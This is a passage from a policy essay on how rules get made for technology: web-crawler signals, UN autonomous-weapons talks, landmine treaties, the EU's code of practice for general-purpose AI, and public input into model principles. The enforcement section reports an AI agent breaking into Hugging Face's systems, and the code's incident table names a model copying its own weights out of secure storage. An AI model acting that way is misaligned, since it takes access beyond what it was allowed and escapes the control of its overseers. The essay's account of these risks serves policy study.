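The companies would rather have no signal than the broad one, so only the narrow one can win their support. Publishers gain from the narrow signal too, but may resist it if they think accepting it will weaken their case for the rest. More drafting can't remove this conflict, though outside pressure could. If the companies expected a court or a parliament to impose terms that would leave them 3 worse off, they would prefer the broad signal, which leaves them only 2 worse off. Google mentioned requests from regulators when it explained its decision, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models already commits its signatories to respect such signals.

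Rough consensus works best when someone can show that an objection is right or wrong. An engineer who says a design will lose packets can test that claim. A publisher who says AI answers take away its readers may be right, but the group would still have to decide who should bear the loss. Some participants argued in November 2025 that such choices belong to legislators.

Compliance is another problem. A badly formatted packet fails at once, so the sender has a strong reason to fix it. If a company trains on pages whose owners said no, nothing breaks, and the company may get a better model than rivals that left those pages out. Outsiders can see a crawler's visits but not what its owner does with the pages, and the same text often appears on other sites. In repeated-game terms, a violation could go undiscovered for a very long time, and the charter excluded auditing. The four companies' promises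 therefore depend on their concern for reputation, on the law, and on each company believing that the others will keep their promises.

The group has increasingly argued about market power. Cooper notes that Kelley's signal has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, both support it. On 25 November, Nottingham told participants that the group was not the place to debate market structure or allege anticompetitive behaviour, and that the chairs would treat sustained arguments about either as disruptive (*Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, 2026).

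## Autonomous weapons: talks under a consensus rule

The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so unlike an IETF working group, they cannot go ahead over the objections of a few participants. In 2014 they began discussing weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing rules, which may or may not be binding.

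An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. As Anews explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot picks the target is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried radar-guided guns that follow fairly simple rules to track and shoot down incoming missiles.

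The CCW dates from 1980 and works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government can avoid the legal duty by not joining. It may still want to stop others from writing the rule, because a treaty with many members can make a weapon disreputable and influence how courts and allies interpret the general law of war.

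### Twelve years of talks

After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, the parties set up a group of governmental experts that was open to all of them. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. These stated that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles were not binding and did not specify which weapons were unacceptable.

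At the 2021 review conference many states wanted to start work on a treaty, but the parties agreed only to keep talking. Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* names Russia, India and the United States among those that doubted the need for a treaty. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more specific task of agreeing on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

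The experts met for thirty days over the next three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report in September 2026. They finally agreed on a description of the weapons they were discussing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman said the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Unlike the purpose-based bans on biological and chemical weapons, this test doesn't require outsiders to prove intent, though they would still have to find out what a weapon's software can do.

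The chairman also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that the machine chooses. If a commander sends a weapon to attack a particular column of tanks, people have chosen the group of targets. If the commander tells the weapon to attack any tank it finds in an area, the machine chooses which ones to hit, and the weapon counts as autonomous.

The report says that states need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law when they use these weapons. But several stricter passages were cut in the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why the chairman deleted one of them. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chairman thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

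The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting the following week at which Brazil regretted that the text no longer required weapons to be reliable and predictable and their actions to be traceable. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Both still thought the text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

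### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). States had to continue informally, and they never formally reviewed the convention's existing protocols.

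Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracks the wording through the last two days of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of events in the article is consistent with the outcome that news agencies reported.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
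| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody could quite define |
| **Friday night** | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | Negotiate | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| **Saturday, about 3:30** | Elaborate | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said Moscow had given no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. Each concession was meant to win Russia over, but Russia could wait for the next one. Buchanan and Tullock expected a holdout to have this bargaining power under a unanimity rule.

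Under the final decision, the expert group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

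The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. It also lists France among the opponents of binding law, which is hard to reconcile with France telling the other parties in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

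### Is existing law enough?

The opponents mainly argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions. These duties apply whether the attacker uses a rifle or an autonomous drone. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It agreed that humans must control the weapons, but said each state should decide how. It also argued that such weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians.

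*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States prefers guidelines to a treaty. In September, the US delegation said that the experts still had to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. The delegation also asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups. Israel said little about substance but insisted that the agreed elements did not settle what kind of instrument should follow.

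Other governments had related worries. India warned against stigmatising a new technology and said that states face different security threats. Turkey said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that references to human control should not require constant, direct human supervision of a weapon.

Some of this is persuasive. A carelessly written treaty could ban a gun that protects a ship from missiles, and a machine that never panics might sometimes harm fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. But the general duties depend on somebody's judgement about a particular attack. If the operator doesn't know what the weapon will strike, it is unclear who weighs the civilian harm against the military gain. Austria fears that each state will answer such questions for itself and that the law will come to mean something different in each army. The United States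 partly concedes this point by asking for more time to clarify the rules, since governments that agreed on what the law requires would have little to clarify.

A specific rule, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, would also be easier to apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants one such rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier or a court could understand that rule without first estimating how predictable the software is.

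Military incentives probably matter at least as much as legal arguments. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working when the link fails. An army that gave up this ability while its enemy kept it could lose battles, so states face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Verification would also be difficult. Software determines whether a drone waits for a human decision, and an update could change this overnight. After a strike, outsiders often can't tell whether a person approved it.

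### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. In October 1995 the parties to the same convention adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them widely. The protocol bans the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids parties to transfer them to anyone, but it has no inspectors.

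Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban since the 1980s. The United States long resisted, partly because it feared a ban would restrict the lasers its forces used to measure distances and guide bombs. It was also developing lasers to disable enemy sensors, and these lasers could injure eyes. In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy and renounced weapons designed to blind permanently. The protocol still permits the other uses, and it does not cover accidental blinding by a lawful laser. The Pentagon soon cancelled one of its portable laser weapons, but the armed forces kept the lasers they valued most.

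The great powers also had a selfish reason to agree. Portable lasers could have been cheap enough for weaker armies to buy, and China had recently displayed such a weapon for sale. The pilots of advanced air forces would have been attractive targets. A state that gave up blinding lasers lost little on the battlefield and gained some protection for its own troops, so it had little temptation to break the rule.

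The protocol seems to have worked, because no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal, though it is hard to say how many would have done so without it. The case weakens the claim that existing law makes a specific ban pointless. States had already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but they disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing one until the protocol settled the matter.

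Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. Acting early did help, because no large industry or military doctrine depended on those lasers yet. But it also helped that the ban covered a narrow class of weapons that the major armies had decided they could do without. Autonomous weapons are already in use, and those armies want more of them.

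### The landmine treaty

The states that adopted the laser protocol failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. In May 1996 they tightened the convention's rules on mines instead. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, whether or not the great powers joined.

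In Oslo in September 1997, governments wrote a treaty on anti-personnel mines under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before parts of the treaty applied. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Three months later, 122 states signed. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and requires parties to clear those already in the ground. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

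The parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though wars have since pushed the number back above 6,000. Many of the countries that joined, such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, were among those mines had harmed most, so the treaty could help many civilians even without the largest armies taking part.

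It may also have influenced some outsiders. The United States has laid almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, but that restraint began before the treaty and has not been reliable. In 2024 the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid mines on a vast scale since invading Ukraine in 2022.

### The withdrawals of 2025

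No state had left the landmine treaty before 2025. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five had left by the end of February 2026. They argued that they were threatened by Russia, which was not bound by the treaty, and that their soldiers should not have fewer options than Russia's. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to make mines again.

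The treaty's exit clause helps explain the timing. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines. The clause also gives a worried government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not lawfully withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected.

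Five withdrawals from a treaty with more than 160 members matter because most members had no prospect of fighting a large army at their border, so their compliance shows little about how the ban holds under pressure. Five of the six European NATO members that have a land border with Russia left. Norway stayed, which suggests that the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable, although Norway's border with Russia is short and remote.

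The treaty has lasted for most of its members, and the states that left had destroyed their stockpiles and must rebuild them at some cost. Its weakness is that those states had to accept a restriction that Russia, their most likely enemy, had refused. The restriction might have been easier to accept if Russia had joined, but Russia could have broken the treaty or left it too.

### Staying in the forum or leaving it

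After the November conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged states to take the issue elsewhere. They have at least two options, including the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In October, 163 states in one of its committees supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

The other route is through the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from a coalition of campaign groups, notes that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a conference on a new protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, though some might not defy Russia and the United States to do it. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the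 original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so one state could still block the result.

Singapore made the best case for keeping the talks in their current forum. Its delegate said in September that a binding treaty might be the gold standard, but it would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks.

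A strong treaty with fewer members can do more good than a weak one that every country joins, depending on who the members are. Suppose the weak treaty would prevent 10% of each country's attacks that escape proper human control, and the strong one would prevent 60% of those by its members. The strong treaty would prevent more attacks if its members would otherwise have carried out more than a sixth of the total. The landmine treaty probably met this kind of condition. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not, because a few military powers are doing much of the development and might not join. But if the weak treaty reached by consensus would change nothing, even a small strong one would be better.

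States don't have to choose only one. The restrictions of 1996 still apply to the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, while most other countries have accepted the full ban of 1997. India objects to parallel sets of rules on autonomous weapons because they could create confusion, which is a real drawback. Work outside the CCW could also put pressure on the talks inside it, since a veto has less effect when other states can proceed without the state that uses it. Russia may be concerned about that prospect, since it told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be "counterproductive".

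## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union could regulate AI companies without their agreement, whereas the states negotiating over autonomous weapons need everyone's agreement, including Russia's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds every company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU. The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote between autumn 2024 and July 2025.

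### What the law requires

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and included no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still debating it. A year later, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the models' developers, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The final Act has a short list of binding duties and provides for a code explaining how to meet them.

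Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities, must also carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

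An engineer can't tell from a word such as "adequate" which tests to run. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. No such standards existed for general-purpose models, and the methods for testing these models were changing quickly, so the code was meant to fill the gap in the meantime.

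The law also allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Companies that stalled the code could therefore have ended up with rules they had less chance to influence. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, existing law stays in place if a state blocks agreement.

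### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs after an open call. They had to be independent and have no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on different aspects of systemic risk.

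Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. They included companies, academics and campaign groups, and governments sent observers. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each in writing and at meetings. The first draft drew 354 written submissions. By the end, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part, according to closing figures passed on by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies.

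These participants advised the drafters but had no vote. The code's chairs could choose between incompatible demands without claiming that anyone had agreed, whereas an IETF chair, who also has a lot of discretion, has to explain why a working group can live with an objection. This let the code's chairs finish in nine months, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. This made practical sense because developers know what their tests can measure and would have to carry out the rules. On the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, companies that would gain from faster bans balanced those that wanted delay. But few AI developers stood to profit from stricter rules on their own models, so most of the pressure for stricter rules had to come from the other participants.

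### Outside testing, draft by draft

The rule on who tests a model before release changed in every version.

| Version | Who tests before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft** | Independent experts as well as the company | None stated |
| **Second draft** | Outsiders, but only if the company lacks expertise or cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond those already on the EU market | The company can rely on its own tests if it finds no qualified assessor |
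| **Third draft** | Outsiders | The model counts as "sufficiently safe" |
| **Final code** | Outsiders as well as the company | The model is as safe as an accepted earlier one, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), developers objected that few qualified evaluators existed and that outside tests could be burdensome and unnecessary. They also feared that the rule would become a system of pre-release approval. Some respondents wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it strict and mandatory. The chairs responded by limiting the duty to particular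 cases and confirming that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) again required outside assessment by default, except for models that were safe enough. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, said the draft gave companies too much room to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards overall were much weaker than in the first draft but welcomed changes that made it harder to avoid outside assessment. Both views are reasonable, because the rule was stricter than in the second draft but still depended on how broadly companies interpreted the exception.

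Developers more clearly got their way on the timing of their safety reports. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office its report before deciding to release a model. The second required the report by the time of release. The final code lets a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided it submits an interim one without delay. The AI Office can object to a model, but the code does not make companies wait for its approval.

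Companies could refuse to sign the code, though they could not veto its text. Slaughter and May reports that several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft. This threat gave developers some bargaining power, because a voluntary code with no major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, even if it could have imposed rules instead. The final rule on outside testing shows that this power had limits.

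### What the final code contains

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency chapter has a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter explains how to comply with copyright law, including by respecting websites' instructions to crawlers. Both are open to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter's process, which works roughly like this:

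1. The company writes a safety framework. It describes levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, says what protections each level requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
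3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The tests must try to bring out everything the model can do, because a model that performs poorly in a careless test may be more dangerous than it looks.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, it has to add protections and assess the model again before going ahead.
5. It reports its results and reasons to the AI Office, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

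Protections can include filtering dangerous training data, blocking harmful requests and initially giving access only to vetted users. Companies must also protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Their security must at least account for an attack by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Security that meets this minimum might not stop a government's intelligence service.

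One weakness of the exception for similar models is that a company may compare a new model with one that was on the market before the code appeared, even if the older model never went through the code's assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A company probably can't use the exception for a clearly more capable model, but it could use it for a smaller or slightly altered version.

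Outside evaluation continues after release. Unless the same exception applies, a company has to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, any written reasoning it produces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

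The deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm. Each runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| **Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage** | 5 days |
| **A death** | 10 days |
| **Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights** | 15 days |

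The company must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A regulator can check these deadlines by comparing dates, just as an inspector can with the 14-day limit on embryo research. Step 4 is harder to check because the code sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes and justifies its own test of acceptable risk. This lets the rules apply to dangers that nobody has measured well yet, but two companies could follow the code carefully and reach opposite decisions about equally risky models. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification only if it has enough expertise to recognise one.

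### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty, but *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act.

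Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that some of the requirements could slow Europe's development and use of AI. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories.

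A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta has to prove its compliance in some other way, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. By contrast, the landmine treaty doesn't bind the United States, Russia and China, which declined to join it. The EU can impose rules on foreign developers because they want access to its market, just as the Montreal Protocol used access to trade to pressure countries outside it. But if a company would rather keep its best model out of Europe than comply, the EU has little control over how it develops that model elsewhere.

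### Too weak or too strict?

Many critics thought the chairs had conceded too much to industry. The third draft dropped the numerical and other performance indicators that earlier drafts had proposed for judging compliance. It also moved several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to a list that companies could choose to consider. The drafters reasoned that other laws dealt with these risks better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, replied that existing EU rules didn't cover risks that come from the models themselves. It cited research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English, even as they got better at understanding it. The CAIDP, another advocacy group, said that making it optional to consider these risks contradicted the Act.

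The final code gave them part of what they wanted. Companies have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which systemic risks their model poses, but discrimination isn't one of the four risks that they must always assess. A company could consider discrimination, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and assess it no further.

Industry critics argued that the chairs had gone beyond the law. Project DisCo, a technology-industry blog, complained that a draft had brought back compulsory outside assessments, which legislators had explicitly rejected when they negotiated the Act. It also objected to detailed instructions for organising companies' testing teams, and to duties that applied to models still in development, which might never go on sale.

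The dispute over outside testing is about how to read Recital 114, part of the Act's introductory text, which refers to testing a model "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Developers read this as a choice between the two. The chairs took "as appropriate" to mean that some cases call for outsiders, and wrote in the second draft that their conditions followed from this recital. The developers are right that the Act doesn't require outside testing of every model, but a code that left the choice entirely to each company would do little to explain when outside testing is appropriate. The code is also voluntary, so a company that disagrees with the chairs can defend its own reading instead of signing. The case that the code goes beyond the law is therefore weaker than it would be if the code were compulsory.

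After publication, the chairs of the safety chapter defended it as "the best framework of its kind in the world", in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also said that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and that the Commission still had work to do. They wanted better protection for whistleblowers, a unit to track new developments in AI, and 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

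The chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 training operations within a few years. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are no longer at the frontier will pass it, and the regulator could waste time on them. A count of operations is easy to check, but developers can also make a model more capable without using more computing power in training. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, and let companies quickly contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk.

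The code is also awkward to revise. According to the preamble to the third draft, the AI Office can encourage updates, but signatories have to sign them. An AI company that dislikes an update could presumably keep to the old code, whereas a party to the Montreal Protocol can't opt out of an adjustment. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### The first months of enforcement

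The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office held technical discussions with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says that such discussions remain its first choice even now that it has stronger powers.

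Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The fines' deterrent effect depends on whether companies expect to pay them. Suppose a company with a turnover of €60 billion could gain €200 million by skipping an assessment and releasing a model a month early. The maximum fine is €1.8 billion, so the company would lose money on average if it had more than an 11% chance of paying it. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, or €180 million, the company would profit even if it was certain to be caught. An order to withdraw the model could cost the company much more, but would do little to control a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

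Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Commission also faced pressure not to act. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

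Staffing is another constraint. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team was less than half the size the chairs had recommended a year earlier. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, but needs approval in the 2027 budget.

Days before the new powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares reports that experts saw the break-in as an example of two risks policymakers had already identified, loss of control and cyberattacks. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, criticised Europe for its silence about the incident.

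On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

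The AI Office's requests for information are legally binding, and a company that ignores one or sends false information can face a fine. This makes them a stronger form of verification than voluntary reports, although the office still depends on the companies for most of what it knows. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own tests on a model. After a year in which nobody could fine them for it, more than 30 companies had not published a training summary, one of the Act's simplest duties.

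### The rules that arrived late

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

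The main reason was that the technical standards were late. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but the work ran well into 2026. Without standards, a bank or hospital would have had to guess how much testing and documentation the law required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses. The final law set fixed dates instead, which helps companies plan but means the rules could take effect before the standards are complete.

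Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Like high-risk systems, these models had no harmonised standards. But the Act's drafters had expected standards for general-purpose models to take time and provided the code as a substitute, which they had not done for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable.

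Postponement can be a sensible way to revise a rule. Legislators changed the date openly, through the normal procedure, and left the main duties in place. The same law added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. A missed deadline doesn't always mean a rule will fail. Russia and the United States both finished destroying their declared chemical weapons, though years after the deadline.

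But the Chemical Weapons Convention already had inspectors who could watch the remaining stocks shrink. The high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone, so there is no similar record of progress. A delay also hurts people who have little say in standards bodies, such as a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare, as Du Pont did when CFC limits seemed unlikely. Their lack of preparation would make another postponement easier to justify.

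A single postponement of 12 to 16 months for a practical reason suggests poor planning more than a law that can't last. A second postponement, after the standards were ready, would be much harder to defend. The EU has so far kept to its dates for general-purpose models, but it has had the power to punish violations for only four months. How long the code lasts will depend heavily on whether the Commission is willing to act against a large developer that breaks the rules, and on whether signatories accept an update with stricter requirements.

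## Public panels that write principles for AI models

The European code sets out what companies must do with their models. Developers also write principles for how their models should behave, and they train the models on them. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its principles the Model Spec. Since 2023 both companies have asked members of the public for help with these principles. The British committee on embryo research also included people from outside science, but it reported to a government, whereas the public panels report to the company that sells the product.

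Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, works roughly like this:

1. A model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A second model, the grader, reads a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" and picks the response that fits it better.
3. Engineers use many of these choices to train a scoring model.
4. They adjust the original model so that its responses get higher scores.

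Because the principles are a separate text, engineers can replace them with someone else's without changing the rest of the training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023.

### From votes to a constitution

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter gave confused answers. As a result, the panel mostly represented Americans who already followed the subject. The researchers expected the filter to introduce little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but it required more than having heard of it.

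Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates. The panel contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but its members never discussed the statements with one another.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or impossible to carry out through training. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This left 275 statements. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

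The researchers then had to choose among the 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one almost twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement 1** | 196 (98%) | 70 (70%) | 266 | 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69 |
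| **Statement 2** | 172 (86%) | 86 (86%) | 258 | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but statement 2 scores higher because both groups like it. The cutoff was 0.723, so only statement 2 would enter the constitution. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% support in each to reach the cutoff.

This resembles the double majority in the Montreal Protocol, which stops rich and poorer countries from outvoting each other. But the protocol defines its two groups in advance, while Polis identifies groups from how participants vote. A minority too small or scattered to form a group gets no special protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is still fair, although the score makes the required majority harder to assemble.

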